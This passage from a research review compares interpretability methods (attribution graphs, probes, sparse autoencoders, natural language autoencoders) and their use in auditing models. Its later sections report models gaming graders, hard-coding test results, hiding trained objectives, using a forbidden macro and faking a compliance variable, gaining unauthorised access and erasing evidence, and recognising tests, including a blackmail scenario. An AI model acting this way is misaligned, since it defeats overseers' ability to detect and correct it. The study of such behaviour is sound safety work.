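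If a million circuits each needed one attribution graph, and each graph took one to two hours to read, one person working full time would need 500 to 1,000 years to read them all. According to Wiblin, the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Several hundred people doing nothing else could finish in a few years, but the developer would have replaced the model by then.

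This calculation leaves out ways that manual work can still get faster. Gao expects that researchers who fully understand a small model will find recurring patterns and use them to build better methods for the next one. The indirect-object algorithm is one such pattern. Language models can also annotate a graph for well under a dollar, and people increasingly check circuits that a machine has described. This makes the second premise less important, though the hours people spend checking still limit the work.

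The third premise holds, but returns diminish for both natural language autoencoders and sparse dictionaries. Dangerous concepts will be among the hardest to cover if they seldom appear in ordinary text, because rare concepts need the largest dictionaries.

More data also helps only if the training target is right. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026, Barez argues that Predictive Concept Decoders and activation oracles treat interpretability as a prediction problem. A system trained to predict might learn to give explanations that sound correct but don't help experts notice mistakes. Barez would instead judge explanations by whether experts can use them to catch errors and whether corrections based on them work. In his main example, a doctor sees that a model has linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, knows that the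 usual assumption doesn't fit this patient, and has the system correct the model.

Steinhardt's proposal to reward explanations for how well they help people partly answers this objection. However, expert corrections are much harder to collect than web pages, so a system that learns mainly from them loses some of the growth expected under the third premise. A language model could replace the expert in training, but it might accept explanations that an expert would reject.

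### Does breadth need language?

Linear probes are cheap and produce no text. To build one, researchers collect activations from texts that have some property, such as containing a lie, and from texts that do not. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that this score is high when the property is present:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Computing a probe's score for an activation *h* with 8,000 entries takes about 8,000 multiplications. A natural language autoencoder built on a model with 70 billion parameters writes about 500 tokens per activation, and each token takes roughly 70 billion multiplications, for a total of 35 trillion. A developer could run a thousand different probes on every activation with less than a millionth of that computation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.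 Sparse autoencoders have sometimes done worse than much simpler methods at similar tasks. The critique in AI Frontiers cites DeepMind's finding that they performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Probes can therefore cover far more text than any method that writes descriptions, but they detect only properties that someone has thought of and collected examples for. Covering a wide range of concepts, including ones that nobody has listed, is harder without written descriptions. Nanda's team made a similar distinction when it assessed sparse autoencoders. It found them useful for discovering the unexpected, but thought researchers with a known question would do better to build a dataset.

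Researchers can also make discoveries with purely numerical tools. A team working with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey spent a month or two studying a chat model's assistant persona and found that the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to correspond to it. A person can recognise one such direction by looking at examples, but nobody can do this for 30 million features, so a machine has to write the descriptions and help people search them.

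Results are sometimes better presented in a form other than ordinary sentences. Barez criticises Predictive Concept Decoders for passing on a flat list of concepts without showing how one leads to another. If the list for a reply contains "urgent", "medicine" and "refusal", a reader cannot tell whether the urgency caused the refusal or nearly prevented it. Barez wants graphs of how concepts combine, and Steinhardt similarly suggests logical formulas. People could still ask questions about such a graph in plain language, and a doctor or a lawyer probably would. The fourth premise is therefore roughly right about how people will use the results, but wrong if it means that every broad method has to work in text.

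### A million units, ten of them dangerous

A broad search also produces false alarms, and an invented example shows how many. Suppose a model has a million labelled units, ten of which contribute to some dangerous behaviour. A researcher who examined 1,000 units at random by hand would have about a 1% chance of including even one of the ten:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

An automated system can instead read all million labels and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose that it catches all ten dangerous units and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If *N* is the number of units, *d* the number that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous units that the system catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

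share of flags that are correct = *dh* / (*dh* + (*N* − *d*)*f*) = 10 / (10 + 999,990 × 0.01) ≈ 0.1%

The system flags about 10,010 units, and roughly 10,000 of them are harmless. This is still valuable because it removes 99% of the model from the search without losing any of the ten harmful ones. But about 999 of every 1,000 flags are wrong, so a flag alone is little reason to think a unit is harmful. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

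Checking every flagged unit by hand would take one person about 40 years at one unit per working day. The flagged units therefore need a second automated test that examines more than their labels, for example by switching each unit off and observing what changes. Suppose this test catches 90% of the dangerous units that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Units examined | Dangerous units flagged | Harmless units flagged | Correct flags |
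|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading labels | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Experiments on flagged units | 10,010 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

This leaves 109 units, which one person could examine by hand in about five months. That is possible only because the labels and experiments have already narrowed the set. The experiments are practical only because the labels came first. An agent that used 760,000 tokens per unit, as DAFI did, would need about 7.6 billion tokens for the flagged units and 760 billion for all of them.

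The second row of the table assumes that the experiments and the labels make different mistakes. If both relied on the same 20 texts, both would probably flag a harmless unit that looked dangerous in those texts, and the second stage would remove far fewer false alarms. A deeper test helps because it adds new information, such as what a unit causes in addition to what it responds to.

The first row holds only if all ten dangerous units have suspicious labels, and some may not. A search for such labels would have missed ADAG's "medication safety deflection" cluster, although the harmful medical advice depended on it.

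## What do broad descriptions miss?

A description can be right about what makes a component fire, or specific enough to identify one activation among thousands, and still be wrong about what that component or activation does. This is the most serious objection to broad automated description, because more computing power does not fix this problem. A system that makes this mistake can repeat it on every unit it describes.

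### How a model adds 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got there, and it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph for the answer shows a different method, with two paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
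- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation that contained the explanation, so Haiku had not switched to the schoolbook method there. They think the explanation doesn't match the computation because Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

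Haiku wrote this account without any tool that reads activations. But language models also write the automated descriptions, and they learned what a plausible account sounds like from the same kind of text as Haiku did.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also shows how a label can miss what a feature computes. It fires in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic citations. One citation is to the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. Haiku seems to find the last digit of the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. An explainer that saw only these texts might label the feature "numbers in citations and tables". That label could predict fairly well where the feature fires, but it would leave out the addition.

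### Automatic labels on arithmetic

Patel and colleagues tested whether their pipeline for annotating attribution graphs could recover this kind of structure. They ran it on about 200 addition problems in Gemma-2-2B. The pipeline produced 1,885 named groups, and a language model sorted the names by what they described.

| What the group's name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A symbol in the prompt, such as a digit or plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
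| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

Typical group names were "plus sign" and "year digits". These names explain almost nothing about how the model adds, but the groups did well on the usual tests. Given a group's description, a model picked the feature belonging to that group from ten candidates 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Patel and colleagues concluded that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group can still reveal nothing about the mechanism.

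ADAG, another automated method, did better on a similar task, so automation alone does not explain the failure. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 10,000 two-digit additions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had ADAG sort the neurons into 256 clusters. For 18 + 24, the clusters included one labelled "sums near 42" and another for even sums. These fit the rules of thumb that earlier research had found in the same model. ADAG groups neurons by what they do across many problems, while Patel's pipeline groups features by descriptions that come mostly from other texts. That may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two studies also used different models and components. ADAG's labels are still incomplete, since the "sums near 42" cluster is also active for sums near 140.

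### Tests of neuron and feature labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the 2023 paper that criticised GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL, treats a label as two claims and tests each. The first is that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. The second is that the neuron passes the concept on to the rest of the model, so changing its activation should change what the model does with the concept. The high error rates mentioned earlier came from the first test, and the lack of causal effects came from the second.

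A label can accurately predict when a neuron fires but not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. For example, a neuron might fire on every city name while later layers get their information about cities from other neurons.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) tested whether label scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions of those models with random parameters, then labelled the features automatically. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. A random network's activations still depend on its input, so a feature can fire reliably on a particular word even though the network has learned nothing. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that the labels describe anything the model learned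 to compute.

The best reply is to describe both what activates a feature and what the feature causes, as the DAFI agent described earlier does. But even a full description of both does not explain how the model gets from one to the other.

Some units may not have a short description. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on 100 questions about capitals twice, once with transcoder features and once with the model's neurons. They found a relevant group for 60% of the features but only 22% of the neurons. For a question about the state that contains Burlington, there was a group for Vermont among the features but not among the neurons.

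### False claims about activations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid some of these problems because they describe a whole activation in its context, but their descriptions also contain invented details. When Claude Opus 4.6 processed a passage about Korean historical records, its NLA described the passage as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage did not mention.

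Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. This is surprising because deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so one might expect training for better reconstruction to favour true claims.

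The descriptions were right more often about the theme of a passage than about names or quotations, and most of their false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente's group therefore recommends reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs. The group could test this advice only on claims about the text. Nobody knows whether it works equally well for claims about the model's reasoning, which auditors most need.

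In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's method to train new NLAs on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Unsupported claims and writing errors became more common as reconstruction improved. Reconstruction quality and an index of these two faults had correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. The difference from Anthropic's flat rate is unexplained, though the two studies used different models and judges.

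Lek's group also checked the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. In an example from one of the group's own NLAs, the text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three other names. The percentages may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation, since a model can infer or plan something the text does not contain.

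The same descriptions carried a lot of information. Given only these descriptions, a judge picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Both results can hold because an invented detail can still convey something true about the text. For example, the reconstructor can infer from the name of the wrong Korean chronicle that the passage is about Korean history.

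In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 claims from descriptions by the released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and changed each one to a false alternative. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of the claims. Paraphrasing a description also made little difference, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on a description's gist.

The 2% is a lower bound, because the method often misses information that the activation contains. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a related test detected it only 28% of the time. Dingeto's linear probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist, so the activation may also hold few specifics. If so, the verbalizer is adding plausible details that the activation doesn't contain.

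### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even a description with no false claims about the text could be wrong about the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld imagine a description that identifies an activation by the words it occurs with, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then explains it by saying that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

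The reconstructor may need only the first part of the description. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score. Neither would replacing it with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, as long as the reconstruction stayed the same. This is because the training objective measures only how close the reconstructed activation is to the original, not what the model does with the activation afterwards.

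*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves the related result that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "angry" and "calm" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead every human reader.

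Such private codes arose when Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents were fully known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. Most of this reliance disappeared with a reconstructor that had never seen the original pair's descriptions, so the wording was a convention between the two models.

Full-sized NLAs show less sign of private codes. Anthropic's NLAs for Claude passed the paraphrase and translation tests described earlier. Denamganaï found no evidence of a private code in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, although the one for Gemma-3-12B seemed to have some private conventions. Readable text is still not necessarily accurate. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner in which an NLA was initially trained to make implausible claims. It rebuilt activations almost as well as a standard NLA, although judges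 found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

### Can an overseer reject a false account?

Someone who oversees a model has to decide between competing accounts of what it did. Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions help with this, using about 95 real conversations for each of two models. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. It then wrote eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. A judge read the NLA's description of an activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account.

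The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats. A judge might do well simply because the rivals sound odd, so Denamganaï also measured a floor by giving the judge a description from a different conversation. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the right description provides:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For example, a floor of 0.56 and a score of 0.615 give a gain of 0.055 / 0.44, or about 12%. The gain was roughly this size for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When the judge read the conversation instead of the description, the gain was between 92% and 100%.

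The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. On that task, methods that used the Qwen NLA gained between 58% and 74%. An overseer might therefore learn from a description that a conversation was about a refund, but not whether the assistant had promised or refused one.

This test is strict in one respect, because it uses a single activation from each conversation, while someone reading many NLA descriptions could look for claims that recur. If Dingeto is right that specific facts are often hard to find in an activation, the verbalizer is also only partly responsible for missing them. But other methods of reading activations did no better. The judge gained 19% on Gemma from an activation oracle's answer to a general request to describe the text, and at most 7% from the words that the activation most directly promotes.

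### Testing descriptions by editing them

Researchers can test directly whether a description explains anything by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente's group did this in the rhyming experiment described earlier, where changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description redirected the rhyme about half the time.

The results support a causal link but not a precise one. Even with a strong edit, fewer than 80% of Opus 4.6's new lines ended with "mouse" or "house", and some were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The choice of layer may partly explain this. Earlier work had located the layer at which Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. When the researchers used an NLA for that layer to replace Haiku's activation entirely with one built from the edited description, Haiku consistently wrote "mouse".

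The edited description contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 received a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The word "penalty" does not itself refer to odd numbers, so the description had apparently captured something that Opus used in choosing its answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

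Šekrst and Geld accept that this activation affects the choice but question what to call it. Fraser-Taliente's group describes it as a belief about the situation. It could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer. The same edit would change the behaviour in all three cases.

They propose making such tests routine. An auditor would edit the explanatory part of a description and check whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support the explanation, which should carry a warning. If it changes, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

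This would work well for rhymes, where anyone can see the result, but it is harder for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente's group found that making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce such claims in the descriptions. Šekrst and Geld point out that this would also happen if the activation only reflected how artificial the prompt looked. An auditor would need an experiment in which a model that suspects a test behaves differently from one that has only noticed odd formatting.

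### Information that does not reach the text

A model may be unable to put some of the information in an activation into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente's group suggests that a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, may be unable to state the trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it. The group calls this concern speculative and does not know how much it limits NLAs.

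Denamganaï provides the most direct evidence that descriptions omit information contained in the activations. Denamganaï gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then repeated each question without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little information about whether it had caused the answer.

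The activations of Denamganaï's two models did contain information about what the model would have done without a hint, which complicates Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion that activations contain little of it. The information was also easy to express in a sentence such as "the hint caused this answer." The descriptions more likely left it out because mentioning the hint would barely have improved the reconstruction. Different training could fix that, but it would not help with information that a model cannot put into words.

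Descriptions of single activations also leave out geometry, meaning how the activations for different inputs are arranged relative to one another. For example, an NLA might correctly describe a model solving 18 + 24 as working towards 42. But the neurons in ADAG's cluster for this problem also respond to sums near 140, and a researcher has to compare thousands of problems to discover that. Lindsey's group found Haiku's last-digit features similarly, by plotting each feature's activity for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

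NLAs may capture information that sparse autoencoders and linear probes miss. Those methods detect information that lies along a direction in activation space. An NLA's verbalizer is a full language model, so it might decode information stored in more complicated ways. This flexibility also makes it more likely to infer things that the activation does not contain.

### Training for truer descriptions

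Researchers have tried to reduce false claims by changing what the training rewards. Lek and colleagues noticed that the usual reward can ignore useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But right and left cancel out on average, so the reconstructor still has no good single guess. If activations and guesses both have length 1, the lowest error it can expect is:

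lowest expected error = 2 − 2‖*μ*‖

Here *μ* is the average of all activations that fit the description. It is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the error stays at 2 and the word doesn't improve the verbalizer's score.

Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to recover right rather than up, so the verbalizer now earns a reward for that word. The table shows the share of claims that contradicted the source text or were not supported by it.

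| Model | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions stayed about as useful for answering questions about the text. They became slightly less useful for predicting whether two of the models would answer a request, and slightly more useful for the third. This is progress, but most claims still lack support. The new reward is also calculated without comparing the description with the text, so an invented detail can still raise it by helping the reconstructor.

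Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the NLA directly for accurate descriptions. After the normal 500 training steps, they added 50 in which Claude Opus judged each description against the source text and several possible continuations. The NLA's claims became substantially more accurate, and the only notable drawback was that it became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had injected into the model.

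The timing of the penalty for false claims matters, because the descriptions became vague when it was applied throughout training. For example, one text was an announcement from a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA penalised throughout training mentioned only an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". The second description contains fewer errors partly because it is less specific.

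The judge in this training also ignores any claim it cannot check, including claims about the model's inner state. The training therefore makes the descriptions' claims about the text more reliable but does not test their claims about the model's reasoning. It could make the unchecked claims more persuasive, because they would appear next to accurate ones.

Dingeto proposes changing the model instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, adds simple classifiers during the model's training so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. A separate probe can then check a description's claims about those facts. Dingeto tested this on a model with 160 million parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.96 at distinguishing true claims from false ones, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. It still scored 0.95 when an adversary rewrote descriptions to make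 them false while keeping the reconstruction score high, whereas the ordinary probe fell to chance.

RECAP gives overseers a check that does not rely on the description. But it works only for facts that developers choose in advance, so it does not help with dangers nobody has thought of. The descriptions improved, but they still stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time.

### Which of these problems also affect circuits?

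Attribution graphs also describe a stand-in, called a replacement model. Its developers judge it partly by how closely its outputs match the original model's. As Šekrst and Geld point out, two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a good match does not prove that the replacement works in the same way as the original. The account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 has the same weakness.

Graphs also depend on labels. Lindsey's group calls its short feature labels "very rough interpretations" and its diagrams subjective simplifications. People, like language models, can give a group of features a name that makes it sound more specific than it is. Circuits traced through a model's own heads and neurons don't need a replacement model, but they still need labels. The earlier tests showed that the label "induction head" leaves out much of what such a head does on ordinary text.

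Circuit researchers have a better way to find their mistakes. When Lindsey's group replaced Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California in the Dallas example, the model answered "Sacramento", as the graph predicted. That prediction would probably have failed if the graph had been badly wrong. Some checks are weaker because the group's method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the changes it measures inside the model are bound to agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

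A graph is also less likely to contain invented details. An NLA can name a person who appears nowhere in the text, while a graph's connections are calculated from the replacement model's parameters. When a graph is wrong, it has usually left something out, because the error terms and the fixed attention patterns hide part of the computation.

The two methods have different weaknesses, so they can check each other. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph then showed that Opus had relied more on a feature for numbers ending in 91 than on the calculator's result. That feature was already active when Opus read the question.

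## Which approach finds more in safety audits?

An audit of a language model is a search for behaviour or motives that its developers did not intend. Researchers can score an audit only if they know what there is to find, so they often train a model to hide something and then ask investigators to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams examined such a model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and searches of the training data. Human teams can audit the same model only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so later studies use AI agents, which can repeat the audit with different tools.

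### A model that exploits its graders

Developers often train a chat model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. The model in this game does whatever it believes reward models score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version built from Claude Haiku 3.5. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal this.

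The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the original game. It could talk to the model, and in different runs it also had a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a sparse autoencoder or a search tool for the training data. To win, the agent's report had to establish that the model knew its quirks were documented biases of reward models, not just list the quirks. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand. They had also added a clause that gives credit for evidence from the model's internals, which an earlier rubric undervalued. The clause is fair, but it helps any tool that produces such evidence.

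According to Anthropic's summary, agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. If runs were independent, ten runs would include at least one win 72% to 80% of the time with an NLA and at most 26% of the time without one. The auditor would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right.

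In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions at points along the response, and found one that identified the habit as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the quirks, an example of how a dictionary can miss rare concepts. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when its training data included the documents about the Oxford study. The NLA's training text did not include them either, but the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters already contained some information about them. A developer auditing its own model would have the same advantage.

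The NLA helped agents connect a quirk to its cause but did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found. It gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, the general text that a model learns from first. Agents found the documents almost immediately by searching for terms like "reward model", and Fraser-Taliente's group describes the NLA as almost a distraction there. Agents did worse when they could also search the data from later training stages, because they expected the cause to be there and mostly looked in the wrong place. The NLA raised the win rate in that condition. It was most useful when the auditor had no incriminating data to search or did not know where to look.

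### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A tool that exposes one hidden objective may miss others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught half of the models the behaviour through example conversations and half through documents describing it. They then trained all of the models not to confess, using a stricter method for half of each group. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

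With ordinary chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The best tools were three ways of prompting the model that do not touch its internals:

- In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format (58.0%).
- In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%).
- In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of its answer (51.6%).

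These rates come from scaffolded versions, in which a second model writes many varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

Tools that use the model's internals were less reliable. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The prompting tools also worked better on some models than on others. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on the document-trained models with milder training, probably because it prompts the model to produce more text like the documents. On the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

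One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. Among the models where it was easiest to detect, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. Another model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that read or change activations helped the agent detect this, but user sampling exposed it in 14 of 16 runs, because the model generated users who mentioned working at Anthropic.

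Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence often did not lead to a correct guess. One model cheats on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The benchmark shows that ordinary chat is too weak a baseline, but it did not include NLAs, so it does not show whether they would do better than scaffolded prompting.

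### Audits of Claude Opus 4.6

In auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers tried to explain behaviour that nobody had planted. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's real first language was Russian, starting well before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five such conversations. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

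This led Fraser-Taliente's group to suspect that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. The broad method helped uncover the problem without the researchers asking about Russian, as its supporters hope such methods will. The researchers think they probably would not have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle.

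The rigged-calculator case used both approaches, with an attribution graph testing the explanation that the NLA had suggested. The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus misreported the result. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch at that token and had not planned to deceive anyone.

Later audits used NLAs to look for concealment. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLAs described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model never mentioned a grader. Bazzani and Mossing cite another case, in which an early version of the same model gained access rights it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The NLAs described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

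Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, questioned how much NLAs had added to such discoveries. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and had the models make five guesses at the cause of each. For the calculator, both models named the reported cause first in all ten attempts. For the language switching, Opus 4.1 named the faulty data first in nine attempts out of ten. Opus 4.5 named it first in three attempts and among its first three guesses in six.

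Karvonen's group knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. An auditor given five guesses also has to eliminate four wrong ones. But the result suggests that plausible explanations are easy to produce, and that a tool is more useful if it helps auditors choose between them. In the language case, the descriptions pointed to one explanation and the training data confirmed it.

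### Suspicion that a model does not express

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so auditors want to know when it suspects one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 for signs of this suspicion on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found suspicion in at least one of the 50 descriptions sampled from it. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

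By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, and both were about designing evaluations.

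These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough. If each description had the same independent chance *p* of a flag, the share of transcripts flagged would be:

share flagged = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

If each description has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, 5% of transcripts are flagged, and if the chance is 0.6%, 26% are. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not as the probability that the model believes it is in a test.

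As expected, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried when they added a direction associated with testing to the activations, and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one. Šekrst and Geld's objection about artificial-looking prompts could apply to this second result.

The scenario mentioned earlier, where the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's written reasoning, was a blackmail test. Claude learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. This test was the only evaluation where Opus voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts.

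The NLA's miss was a failure of coverage. Suppose that a response has 4,000 tokens and a remark about the test takes up 40. A sample of 50 tokens covers 1.25% of the response, and has only about a 40% chance of including any part of the remark:

1 − (1 − 40/4,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.4

Taking more samples would have solved only part of the problem, because even the descriptions right beside the model's remarks did not mention its suspicion. Someone reading the transcript would have found the remarks easily. A low rate of suspicion in NLA descriptions is therefore poor evidence that a model has none, especially in long responses.

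### Reading activations or reading the transcript

A description of an activation can seem to reveal something new when a careful reader could have inferred it all from the text. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that methods that produce such descriptions can succeed on earlier benchmarks without any access to the model's internals. A fair test must therefore compare these methods with someone who has only the transcript.

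Bazzani and Mossing built three kinds of audit test for NLAs on Qwen3-8B. In one, about traits of a text's author, a stronger model did better from the text alone. Another used the tasks in which a tool was broken and Qwen invented a result. Descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records", and honest transcripts produced false alarms only about 1% of the time. Results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the NLA. An auditor with the full log might also notice that the tool had never returned that result.

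The third test measured whether NLA descriptions reveal the cause of a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If it chose the marked option, the researchers removed the square and asked again. The square had caused the mistake if Qwen now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. A judge then had to use NLA descriptions at the last square to tell these two cases apart. None of the changes to the NLA helped on this test, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps.

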